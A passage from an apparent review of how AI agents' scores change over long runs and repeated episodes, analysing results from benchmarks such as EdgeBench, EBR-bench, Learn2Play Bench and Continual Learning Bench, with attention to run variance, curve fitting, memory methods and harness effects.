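The gradual rise in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average OpenTTD score, from 4.8 to 15.2, came entirely from one of its three runs. The final scores have a standard deviation of 26.4. Three non-negative scores that average 15.2 can only vary that much if two of them are practically zero, so the third run must have finished at about 46. Since a best-so-far score never falls, the other two runs scored practically nothing for the whole twelve hours.

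Such differences between runs are common in the full score tables. When Opus 4.8 had to repair a damaged tool for speeding up Python code, it scored 57.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 21.9. GLM-5.1 had only two valid runs on building a compiler for the programming language Lua, and their mean of 40.9 and standard deviation of 57.9 imply that one scored about 82 and the other zero. But the three runs of Opus 4.8 on restructuring a program called Copier all scored 98.9. Three runs are too few to estimate well either the standard deviation or how often an agent will make a breakthrough.

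Opus 4.8 had the highest average over the 134 tasks, but it scored zero in all three runs of a task to rebuild several parts of PocketBase, a program that stores and serves data for apps. GPT-5.5 scored 62.5 in all three of its runs. GPT-5.4 had a mean of 20.8 and a standard deviation of 36.1, so by the same arithmetic as in OpenTTD it scored 62.5 once and zero twice.

*EdgeBench* does not report how many curves have each shape, but its scores for the 51 public tasks allow a partial count for the later hours. Between hours six and twelve, GPT-5.5's mean score rose by less than one point on 17 of these tasks and by ten points or more on 11. Those 11 tasks, six of them in formal mathematics, account for about three fifths of the total gain in that period. Late plateaus and large late gains are therefore both common. These scores don't show how many of the large gains were jumps, because they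 are two hours apart and combine several runs.

GPT-5.5's average over the same 51 tasks does not show this division. It rose from 38.2 at hour six to 40.3, 42.1 and finally 43.1, as if progress were slowing slightly on every task.

### The average over 134 tasks

ByteDance fits the average with a log-sigmoid, a curve that is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic axis:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

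Here t is the time since the start of the run, S(t) is the average best-so-far score at that time, and S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At the midpoint, t_mid, the denominator equals 2, so the score is half the ceiling. The exponent β sets the steepness. At twice the midpoint time, the score reaches two thirds of the ceiling if β is 1, and four fifths if β is 2.

The averages for Opus 4.8 show how closely the formula can follow the data:

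| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, average of 134 tasks | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Formula | 39.0 | 45.6 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 51.5 |

The bottom row uses a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.82 hours and a β of 1. These are rough values that match the six averages, not the ones ByteDance estimated from the full curves. With such an early midpoint, the whole table falls in the upper half of the S, where the curve flattens. The agent gained 6.7 points between hours two and four, but only 0.4 between hours ten and twelve.

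ByteDance measures the fit with R², the share of the variation in the averages that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. R² was at least 0.997 for all five models. The formula also fit each of the six task families well, although the averages were noisier in the smaller families. ByteDance then extended the runs to 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models, and to 72 hours on 18 tasks with two models. R² was still at least 0.993. The 72-hour result is encouraging, but it covers only a small part of the benchmark.

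This high R² is weaker evidence for the log-sigmoid than it seems. A best-so-far average can only rise or stay level, and each point includes all earlier gains, so any flexible rising curve is likely to fit it well. ByteDance also ran a better test by comparing the log-sigmoid with other formulas. The log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points, three other S-shaped curves had errors between 0.398 and 0.404, and a straight line on a logarithmic time axis had an error of 0.717. The data therefore support a curve that flattens, but hardly favour one S-shaped curve over another. ByteDance acknowledges this and prefers the log-sigmoid because it can be derived from a theory of how agents unlock the parts of a task.

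The error of the fit also fell steadily as ByteDance averaged over more tasks, from one to all 134, as one would expect if the jumps on different tasks come at different times. The formula describes the whole set of tasks, and ByteDance says that a single task need not follow it.

These averages cannot show regressions because ByteDance averages best-so-far scores, which can never fall. The charts of single tasks show the best-so-far score as the main line and individual submissions as faint dots. An appendix to *EdgeBench* mentions a measure of regression, but the published score tables contain no values for it, so they do not show how often the current score fell in these roughly 2,000 runs.

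A few of the two-hourly means dip slightly. On a set of programming problems, GLM-5.1's mean fell from 10.0 at hour six to 8.0 at hour eight, then rose to 10.6. These dips aren't regressions either. A change in the number of valid runs behind the mean would produce them, although ByteDance doesn't explain them.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) later used the same type of curve to compare a single agent with small organisations in which a lead agent hires others, analysing 784 runs on 49 of the tasks. After twelve hours, the mean best-so-far score was 0.185 for the single agent, 0.192 for organisations that could hire two agents and 0.198 for those that could hire four. The organisations overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead. But the final differences are only 0.7 and 1.3 points on a scale of 100, and *Avalon-M1* advises caution about their size and the time of the crossover.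 Two runs of the same agent on these tasks can differ by 80 points, so such a small advantage could easily depend on a few lucky runs.

### A twelve-hour run on gravitational-wave data

*EdgeBench* describes one run in detail, which shows where the jumps in a single curve can come from. An agent based on GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational waves, from two merging black holes, using the raw signals of the two LIGO detectors at Hanford and Livingston. It had to recover the waveform at each detector, a spectrogram for each (a plot of how the signal's frequencies change over time), and the speed and separation of the black holes. The agent had no internet access and had to wait two minutes between submissions.

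In twelve hours the agent made 224 submissions, and the software added 23 hidden evaluations. The best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of the 224 submissions raised it by 0.1 points or more. Some of the others came close to the best score so far, and some fell far below it.

The total is a weighted sum of five component scores, which ended as follows:

| Component | Weight | Final score | Points in the total |
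|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford waveform | 0.15 | 95.0 | 14.3 |
| Livingston waveform | 0.15 | 57.1 | 8.6 |
| Hanford spectrogram | 0.20 | 42.7 | 8.5 |
| Livingston spectrogram | 0.20 | 44.7 | 8.9 |
| Speed and separation | 0.30 | 89.0 | 26.7 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 67.0 |

The first valid submission scored 42.8. The agent then replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, which improved the speed and separation curves and raised the total score to 47.1. Over the next hours it centred its analysis on the moment of the merger and worked on aligning the signals from the detectors. It reached 52.3 after 40 submissions, seven of them useful.

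The largest jump came between hours four and five, when the total rose from 52.3 to 59.7. General changes to the signal processing had stopped helping, and the component scores showed that speed and separation were limiting the total. The agent concentrated on calibrating its model of the two black holes. That component rose 24.8 points, from 64.2 to 89.0, which at a weight of 0.30 accounts for the entire 7.4-point jump in the total. The agent made 17 submissions in that hour and five of them improved the best score, so the jump did not come from a single discovery.

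Between hour five and the middle of hour twelve, the agent raised its Hanford waveform score from about 47 to 95. This gain was almost twice as large as the component gain in hour five, but the waveform's weight was only 0.15, so it added 7.2 points to the total over more than six hours. On the chart, this looks like slow tuning after a breakthrough. With equal weights of 0.20, the jump in hour five would have added 5.0 points and the waveform gain 9.6. The shape of a learning curve therefore depends partly on the score's design.

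The run also has clear limits as a reconstruction of the science. Both spectrograms had final scores below 45, and ByteDance notes that calibration and a search for good parameters don't replace a coherent analysis from start to finish. The run's final score is fairly typical of the three GPT-5.5 runs in the score table, which averaged 64.5 with a standard deviation of 2.2. The final scores don't show whether the other runs also jumped in the fifth hour.

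How often an agent improves its best score is a poor guide to its final score, because a few large gains can add up to more than many small ones. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of submissions that set a new best, but it finished with an average of 39.3. Opus 4.8 came first with 51.3, although it submitted less often than GPT-5.5.

### Do newer agents learn faster?

ByteDance also claims that the learning speed of the best agents doubles about every three months. To measure it, the researchers selected 18 tasks on which different models scored similarly on their first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100. They gave each model three runs per task and recorded how much its best score rose within two hours. The models came out between September 2025 and May 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which came out 221 days earlier.

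An eightfold increase is three doublings, so the doubling time based on these two models alone would be 74 days. The figure of about three months comes from a trend line through the two leading models at each release date.

The similar first attempts only partly separate learning from what a model already knew, because a newer model may know more about improving a solution even if its first attempt is just as crude. The newer GPT models also submitted more often, so luck could explain some of their improvement. Luck alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because a larger share of the newer models' submissions set a new best. If the attempts were random draws, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of beating the previous nine and the hundredth only a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating all those before it, so extra attempts would lower that share.

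A two-hour limit can change which model ranks first. On a task about packing irregular shapes, GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.8 by 22.4 to 11.2 after two hours, but Opus 4.8 led by 44.2 to 24.1 after twelve. Stopping at two hours favors agents that start quickly and misses later breakthroughs. The limit is in clock time, so a model that responds faster can do more work before reaching it.

Eighteen tasks and less than nine months of releases are a narrow basis for a general law. The models also ran in different harnesses, so the measured gains reflect both the model and its harness. The trend can't last long on these tasks, because an agent that starts with 7 points can gain at most 93. The evidence is good enough to say that the best agents of spring 2026 improved much more within two hours than those of the previous autumn, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how fast their successors will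 learn.

### Other long runs

Other studies have followed agents through long tasks, but with fewer kinds of work or less attention to the curves. In *AutoLab* (2026), by Xu, Chen, Huang and colleagues, agents try to improve 36 working programs that are slower or less accurate than they could be. According to *EdgeBench*, most *AutoLab* tasks run for two to four hours, only a few run for more than six, and performance curves are not the study's main result. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), by Chi, Hong, Jiang and colleagues, tracks improvement on 47 engineering design tasks over repeated cycles of optimisation, so its horizontal axis is closer to a count of attempts than to elapsed time. *MLE-bench* (2025), a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, includes one 100-hour experiment in which the researchers graded snapshots of the agent's best attempt over time.

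Comparing agents with people helps show whether a plateau comes from the task or the agent. In *Humans still beat AI in the long horizon* (2026), Mang, Liu, Peng and colleagues studied both in a long programming contest where contestants could test and revise their solutions. The agents reached a plateau while strong human contestants kept improving on the same problems, so the agents can't have stopped because there were no points left to gain. ByteDance objects that the study covers only one type of contest and a few tasks. It also warns against extrapolating the human curve, which looks almost straight but may be the early part of a longer S-curve. *EdgeBench* can't settle the matter because it records how many hours human experts needed, not how their scores changed during those hours.

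In a public experiment described in Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025), an independent developer had Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue. The agent took 813 hours to finish the game the first time and 406.5 hours the second. The developer kept changing the harness during the first run but didn't change it during the second, so the shorter time is not evidence that the agent learned from its first game.

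The Pokémon experiment also included a plateau caused by something the model had learned in training. The agent spent many hours looking for an item called Tea, which a player needs to get past a guard in a later remake of the game. Pokémon Blue has no such item, so searching longer could not have helped.

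## Repeated games and series of related problems

An agent that plays the same game 30 times starts from the opening position each time and keeps only its notes or the record of earlier games in its context. It can't raise its score by continuing unfinished work, as an agent in a twelve-hour run can, so a rise in its scores is better evidence of learning. Results differ widely between games. Leading agents made no visible progress in 30 playthroughs of one board game, but most agents improved clearly within five to ten episodes on a set of newly invented games.

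### Thirty playthroughs of one board game

*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which agents repeatedly play the opening part of the card game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and tries to complete objectives, 21 of which count towards the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, chose the game because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it well from training. A person needs two to four hours for one playthrough and may need dozens of playthroughs to master the game.

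The agent receives the rulebook, a database of the cards and a map, and it can take notes. It plays 10 or 30 times and is told to score as highly as possible in the last fifth of the playthroughs. In the longer version, it can therefore experiment for 24 playthroughs before the six that count.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had roughly flat scores over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 out of 21. The expert score comes from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game. It shows that the models had plenty of room to improve, but not how fast a person would have improved. Epoch AI guesses that newcomers would complete between 0 and 8 objectives on their first try. Newer models scored modestly higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

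Poor tactics kept the scores low. "Fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and can play about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and lasted 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert. These numbers fit a 24-card deck that loses one further card per round. An agent that cut its fatigue from 2.1 to 1.1 cards a round would then gain almost four rounds a day, so even a modest tactical improvement should have shown up in the scores.

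The agents also experimented very little. Players build their deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 basic types of deck, but each model used one type in between 50% and 100% of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many types as the older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted. It ended each day early in ways that cause no fatigue, so its fatigue figures dropped sharply, which looks like a tactical breakthrough on a chart.

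To find out whether better notes would help, Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. In the ten-playthrough version, the guide added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, which Epoch AI called a modest effect. After publication, it replaced the guide with one that had more specific step-by-step instructions, and the gain was larger. The agents appear to be better at following a detailed plan than at working one out from their own games.

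Epoch AI used a simple harness, and a better one might still produce a rising curve. However, a few informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex brought no significant improvement.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

Agents did learn in a set of games where the main challenge is to discover the rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games with unfamiliar or deliberately odd rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. The agent sees the available actions and their results, but not the rules. It plays five episodes of each of 15 games and ten of each of the five hardest, and does this three times, starting from scratch each time.

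Li and colleagues scale the scores so that 100 is the best known or estimated result for each game. Their "learning gain" is the average score in the last episodes minus the average in the first, using two episodes at each end for the shorter games and three for the longer ones. In the average over all games, the five hardest count three times as much as the others. The table shows the gains on five games for four models, all in the OpenCode harness.

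| Game | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimordialSoup | +2.7 | +35.5 | +8.0 | +1.1 |
| GemForge | +22.9 | +17.1 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
| Catnip | +10.3 | +23.1 | +16.8 | +6.5 |
| Dungeon | +23.8 | +26.5 | +35.2 | +42.6 |
| SynergyCorp | +41.5 | +22.5 | +47.1 | −4.1 |
| Average of all 20 games | +23.0 | +23.8 | +17.1 | +19.8 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average gain, but their gains differ by almost 33 points on PrimordialSoup, a game about chemical reactions. Many agents stopped at one intermediate product in this game, and only those that found another chain of reactions got further. The gap is much larger than the variation between trials, which had standard deviations of 5.5 points for Astra and 2.1 points for Opus. The gain of −4.1 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash on SynergyCorp is far less certain, with a standard deviation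 of 23.2 points. Gemini also had the highest average score of the four on that game, so it had less room to improve.

Single trials contain both jumps and plateaus. In RedEye, where the player must rescue a ship's passengers, Opus 5 failed at first, then worked out whom to contact and in what order, and scored 100 in the ninth and tenth episodes. In the fourth episode of Model Auditor, Opus 5 began writing programs to search for the hidden rule, and it scored 100 in that episode and the next.

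In GemForge, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems, and the best possible score is 791 before scaling. One Opus 5 trial scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83, and the plateau came from a note the agent had written to itself. The agent had tried to combine jade with opal and got only slag. In its instructions to itself for the fifth episode, it then ruled out a whole class of combinations it had never tested.

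### What the agent carries over

Li and colleagues also ran agents that forgot everything between episodes, to separate learning from luck. They compared these with agents that carried experience forward in five different ways. The table gives the average learning gains over all 20 games.

| Method | What carries over | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | −5.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
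| Memory | Full records of earlier episodes | +11.4 | +16.9 | +5.9 |
| Reflexion | Written lessons from each episode | +11.6 | +14.8 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | Short reusable pieces of reasoning | +12.3 | +8.3 | −0.4 |
| EvoTest | A revised prompt and a program that tracks the game | +9.4 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | Action sequences from successful episodes | +0.7 | +4.8 | −2.9 |

Without memory, none of the three models improved. The gains in the other rows therefore come mostly from what the agent carried over, not from easier later episodes or luck. Full records did best on average across the three models, which suggests that summaries can lose evidence the agent needs later, as in the GemForge trial. But with Opus 5, four of the methods are within three points of each other, and their standard deviations between trials are 2.5 to 3.9 points, so the table doesn't support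 ranking those four.

The harness made a larger difference than most of these choices. Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode, where the model decides when to look back at earlier feedback or run a calculation, and 27.1 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 in OpenCode and 22.2 in Codex. But a flexible harness doesn't suit every model. GPT-5 Mini's best scores averaged 34.0 in OpenCode, against 48.7 with the fixed procedure and no memory.

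In half of the games, the menus, characters or layouts change from one episode to the next while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions that repeat one instance. Claude Sonnet 5's average rise per episode fell from 4.90 points to 2.23 when the instances changed, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Much of what Sonnet 5 learned applied only to the instance it was playing. In SynergyCorp, for example, it tested each new boss from the beginning, whereas Opus 5 had learned which items on a boss's desk indicate what that boss likes and could often choose well immediately.

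### People and agents on the same games

Li and colleagues also recruited 21 to 30 students to play each game and did not allow them to use code. The best player of each game had an average peak score of 84.3, slightly above the 81.8 of the best agent, Opus 5 in Claude Code. This compares the best of more than twenty people, chosen separately for each game, with the average of three trials of one agent. The average participant peaked at 43.6 and had a learning gain of 10.4 points, smaller than that of most models in OpenCode.

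Good human players repeated themselves less from one episode to the next than Opus 5 did. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of the action sequences in consecutive episodes on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ten-action episodes with six actions that match in order have a similarity of 0.6. In the games that repeat the same instance, the average was 0.54 for the top three human players of each game and 0.66 for Opus 5 with the six methods in the table. One of those methods has no memory, so that agent couldn't deliberately try something new. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code and OpenCode, with which Opus 5 learned most.

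After a drop in score, people set a new personal best in the next episode in 33% of cases (13 of 39) and agents in 22% (52 of 238), but with so few human cases the difference could easily be chance. People don't always keep exploring either. Over five episodes of Model Auditor, one of the two highest-scoring human players ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0.

### Groups that don't learn to coordinate

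*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) reports a coordination experiment in which people improved and models did not. Each player in a group of 2 to 17 picks a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate. After each round, they learn whether the total is too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by exactly how much. A game ends when the group hits the target or after 15 rounds. Each session has ten games, and the models keep the results of all earlier games in their context.

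In an earlier experiment, human groups needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game (three to four fewer by the fifth) when they learned only the direction of the error, and 0.57 fewer when they learned its size. Most of the models' trends were close to zero, but Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly got worse when it reasoned step by step and received exact errors, taking 0.89 more rounds with each game.

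Players in this experiment can perform well and still show a flat trend. In small groups with direction-only feedback, DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7 rounds on average, compared with 9.3 for people. Other flat curves reflect the 15-round limit. Groups of four to seven Llama 3.3 players without step-by-step reasoning never solved a game with exact feedback, so each of those games was recorded as 15 rounds, which would have hidden any partial improvement.

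The models changed their numbers too often and by too much. A perfect correction would move a group's total by exactly the size of the error. Human groups moved it by about 77% of the error and model groups by 139%, so a model group whose total was 100 too high would typically end up 39 too low. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, which made the task easier for everyone else. No model player did this in any condition. Maini and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

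### Series of problems

The same question arises when an agent works through a series of related problems instead of repeating one game. An early benchmark, *EvaLearn* by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gave models problems of one type in sequence so that they could use their earlier solutions. Some models benefited and others did worse.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the *EvaLearn* problems and five other benchmarks. In its main method, the model tries the same problem up to 20 times with all its earlier attempts in view. Averaged over the six benchmarks, accuracy was 66.8% without feedback and 71.0% when the model criticised its own answers. On the *EvaLearn* problems, self-criticism added 6.9 points.

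Methods that carry over lessons from other problems are closer to the original idea of *EvaLearn*. They did worse, averaging between 62.1% and 64.0%, but used far less computing. On a set of competition maths problems, one of them scored 74.7% with 11,000 tokens, while repeated attempts without feedback scored 74.1% with 107,000.

When the models were told after each attempt whether their answer was right, accuracy on the maths problems rose to 84.6%, with almost the same number of tokens as without feedback. Part of this gain is not evidence of learning, because a model can keep an answer marked correct and guess again if it is marked wrong.

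The effect of misleading feedback indicates more clearly that the models respond to feedback. When o4-mini was told that every answer was correct, its best accuracy on the maths problems was 73.3%, compared with 91.1% when it judged its own work. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell less, from 93.3% to 90.0%.

Tu and colleagues found that most of the gains came in the early rounds, but the peak round varied by subject. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged its own answers, it did best in round 6 of 20 on the maths problems and in round 17 of 20 on a set of coding problems. These results identify only the best round, so they don't show whether the model kept its accuracy afterwards.

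#### Ladders of professional tasks

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses tasks that are closer to ordinary work. Its 120 tasks come from fields such as finance, engineering and healthcare, and each has five levels that build on one another. In one task, the agent first lists the faults in an old chip design, then diagnoses one of them, repairs the design, gets the repair approved and finally writes a notice for customers. If the agent fails a level, the later levels count as failed too. Files and application records last until the end of a task, while the agent's notes and skills can carry over to the next one.

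Each of 17 combinations of model and harness took the whole exam twice. In one run, it had a single submission per level. In the other, if it failed a level, it was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. The best combination, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the levels with a single submission and 47.7% with feedback and a second try.

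The next table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of tasks that an agent completed up to and including each level. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and the other two ran in the Hermes-Agent harness.

| Level | Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.67 | −0.83 | +9.17 | +3.33 |
| 2 | +7.50 | +5.83 | +13.33 | +0.83 |
| 3 | +1.67 | +5.00 | +14.17 | +0.83 |
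| 4 | +8.33 | +8.33 | +16.67 | 0.00 |
| 5 | +3.33 | +9.17 | +12.50 | 0.00 |
| All levels | +5.50 | +5.50 | +13.17 | +1.00 |

Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same average gain, 5.5 points, but it is spread very differently over the levels. DeepSeek lost 0.83 points at the first level and gained 9.17 at the fifth. With 120 tasks, the loss is a single task (67 instead of 68), which can easily happen between two separate runs. The gain is 11 tasks, from 5 to 16, which is harder to attribute to chance. For someone who needs whole projects finished, DeepSeek's result more than tripled, which the average doesn't show.

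In the second run, Opus 5 completed the first level of 103 tasks but all five levels of only 28. This doesn't mean that it got worse as it went along. It passed the fourth level in 40 of the 47 tasks where it reached that level, a higher rate than at the second level, where it passed 68 of 103. The higher rate isn't evidence of learning either, because the tasks where it reached the fourth level are probably the ones that suit it best.

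Grading also adds noise. An AI grader checks each submission against a checklist of about 27 items on average, and the submission has to meet all of them. In a sample, the grader agreed with people on 96.9% of items. If its errors were independent, it would agree with people on all 27 items about 42% of the time. Errors probably cluster on difficult items, so the true figure may well be higher.

The exam can't yet show how much the agents learned from earlier tasks, because the two runs differ in both feedback and the number of submissions. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that repeating the same run with the harness reset before every task would separate these effects from memory.

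### Fresh starts and continuous runs

The flat curves of EBR-bench and the rising ones of *EdgeBench* can both be right, partly because they plot different scores. *EdgeBench* plots the best score so far, while EBR-bench plots the score of each playthrough. In Learn2Play Bench, Opus 5 without memory averaged 36.6 points per episode and didn't improve, but its best episode averaged 53.4. A best-so-far curve would have risen by about 17 points without any learning. This effect is large, but lucky attempts can't explain every rise in a long run, such as when an agent adds one checked proof after another.

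Agents in long runs also keep what they have made. Even in the game tasks of *EdgeBench*, such as NetHack and OpenTTD, the agent writes a program that plays the game. Once a good tactic is in the code, the agent doesn't have to remember it. An agent playing Earthborne Rangers, by contrast, has to apply its notes afresh on every turn. None of these studies of repeated play compared a saved program with notes on the same game, so the size of this effect is unknown. Li and colleagues varied what the agent remembered, but every episode began from the start. A direct test could let one group of agents write and keep a program that plays Earthborne Rangers, and give another group only notes.

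Long runs often provide more feedback as well. The agent that analysed gravitational waves made 224 submissions in twelve hours. An agent in EBR-bench gets at most 30 final scores, although it also sees the result of every move. Researchers have tested the content of feedback more than its frequency. Tu and colleagues found that knowing whether an answer was right raised accuracy for the same number of tokens. In the coordination game, however, being told the exact error helped people in groups of every size but had inconsistent effects on models.

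Epoch AI favours another explanation, that agents remain limited by what they saw in training. Programming and mathematics, which make up much of *EdgeBench*, are more familiar to them than an obscure board game. But most agents improved in Learn2Play Bench even though its rules were new to all of them, so unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't prevent learning. Newer models can't fully explain the different results either, because even GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, gained 9.2 points in OpenCode.

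The kind of knowledge required may matter more. In Learn2Play Bench, an agent can gain many points by discovering one hidden rule, while EBR-bench provides the rules at the start and tests whether the agent can plan with them. Agents in Learn2Play Bench also had trouble with planning. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 had learned which guests had to stay apart but assigned rooms so greedily that it had no safe room left for a later guest. No study has varied the familiarity of a game while keeping its difficulty, its feedback and the agent's memory the same.

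## Experiments on the causes of plateaus, jumps and regressions

A log can show that an agent's score jumped just after the agent changed its method, but not that the change caused the jump. To find a cause, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks with one thing changed and compare the scores. Several groups did this in 2026, and most changed the agent's memory. Their experiments explain some plateaus and regressions fairly well, but the evidence on jumps still comes mainly from logs.

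### One long run against six short ones

*EdgeBench* tested whether experience helps an agent on long runs beyond giving it more chances to get lucky. Claude Opus 4.8 had twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In the continuous runs, it kept its files, feedback and history throughout. In the restarts, it made six separate two-hour attempts and lost everything after each one, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

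ByteDance also estimated how the restarts would have done at earlier times. After four hours the agent has made two attempts, and the result depends on which two of the six they happen to be. The estimate therefore averages over every possible choice:

estimate after k attempts = average, over all sets of k attempts, of the highest score in the set

Suppose the six attempts scored 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 and 60. The estimate is 30 after two hours (the mean), 40.7 after four, 47.5 after six and 60 after twelve. If every attempt scores 0 or 1, this is the usual estimate of pass@k. The estimate becomes less reliable towards twelve hours, because the six attempts form only one set of six. The twelve-hour value for a task is its highest score, which a single lucky attempt can set.

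The 6.9-point gap is good evidence that continuous work helps this agent. But it totals about 117 points over 17 tasks, so large differences on two or three tasks could account for all of it.

When an agent restarts, it loses its half-written program as well as its knowledge, and it has to read the task materials again. If a compiler takes five hours to write, no two-hour attempt can finish it, however much the agent has learned. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 6.9 points came from lessons and how much from unfinished work.

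### The same problems with and without a history

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the lessons. It runs each agent through six series of related problems, both with and without the agent's history. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names. In another, it plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits. In most of the series the agent has no unfinished product to continue, although it does keep its workspace in the sales forecasting series.

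The gain on a problem is the score with the history minus the score without it. Since both scores come from the same problem, an easy problem late in the series doesn't count as learning. To compare series with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without)

On the database questions, an agent gets more points for a correct answer if it uses fewer queries, and none for a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code scored 22.1 out of 40 with its history and 8.2 without it, a gain of 13.9 out of a possible 31.8 points (43.6%).

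The best average gain over the six series was 25.4%, for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context. With a notepad it had to keep up to date, the same model gained 18.2%. The table breaks down these averages using the published totals for each series.

| Series | Full history (%) | Notepad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio channels from 90 scans | 24.0 | 23.1 |
| 19 repairs to Python code | 22.6 | 8.0 |
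| Survival estimates from 20 data sets | 6.9 | 16.5 |
| 40 database questions | 25.3 | 11.2 |
| 120 poker hands | 2.8 | −24.5 |
| 12 sales forecasts | 70.9 | 75.0 |
| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 |

The notepad was slightly better than the full history for forecasting sales, but Sonnet 4.6 won much less at poker with its notepad than without any memory: 115 big blinds (the standard forced bet, used here as the unit of profit) compared with 317. The opponents changed style four times, so advice that was right against one style may have been wrong against the next, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

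Asawa and colleagues ran the agents with a history five times but those without one only once, and the published margins of error leave out the noise in that single baseline run, which can be large. Five set-ups of GPT-5.4 without a history won between 65 and 142 big blinds, so a difference of a few dozen means little. The notepad's loss of 202 is well outside that range.

In all twelve combinations of model and memory, a history helped with the radio scans, the database and the sales forecasts. In the other three series, it lowered the score in 16 of 36 cases. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same design to AI research tasks and leaves the first task out of the comparison, because neither agent has any experience yet and any gain could only be noise.

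### Longer contexts and fresh contexts

When an agent's context fills up, the harness condenses it and details are lost. To measure the effect, *EdgeBench* ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens, keeping the files and the rest of the harness the same. With the longer context, the model scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

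The gap narrowed over the last ten hours, when the agent with the shorter context gained 1.4 points more. It should have widened if condensing destroyed useful lessons hour after hour. Most of the benefit evidently arises early, perhaps because a longer context lets the agent keep all the task materials in view while it plans, though the scores don't show that this is the reason. Context length also matters for ranking models. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points over the full benchmark, but it had the longer context in most of its runs. Its lead may owe as much to the context as to the model, though the task sets differ.

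In a second experiment, ByteDance compared continuous runs on 14 tasks with runs in the Ralph loop, which repeatedly restarts the model with only its files and notes. GPT-5.5 averaged 42.6 in continuous runs and 43.4 with the loop, and GPT-5.4 averaged 26.1 and 27.6. An agent can apparently lose its whole conversation without scoring lower if its files and notes survive. This suggests that much of the damage in the earlier restart experiment came from deleting the workspace, although that experiment used a different model.

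The averages are similar, but scores on individual tasks differ widely. With the loop, GPT-5.5's score rose from 77.0 to 97.3 on writing advertising copy and fell from 75.1 to 58.6 on the special case of Fermat's Last Theorem. With three runs per task, such differences are hard to interpret. On the PocketBase task, GPT-5.4 scored points in one of its three continuous runs but in none with the loop. If one run in three normally succeeds, three runs will all fail about 30% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the loop is worse.

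### Causes of plateaus

The table lists causes that researchers have put forward for each shape, with the strongest kind of evidence for each.

| Shape | Possible cause | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | No memory of earlier attempts | Experiment |
| Plateau | Missing prerequisites | Scoring rules and logs |
| Plateau | Uninformative feedback | Experiment, but only on short problems |
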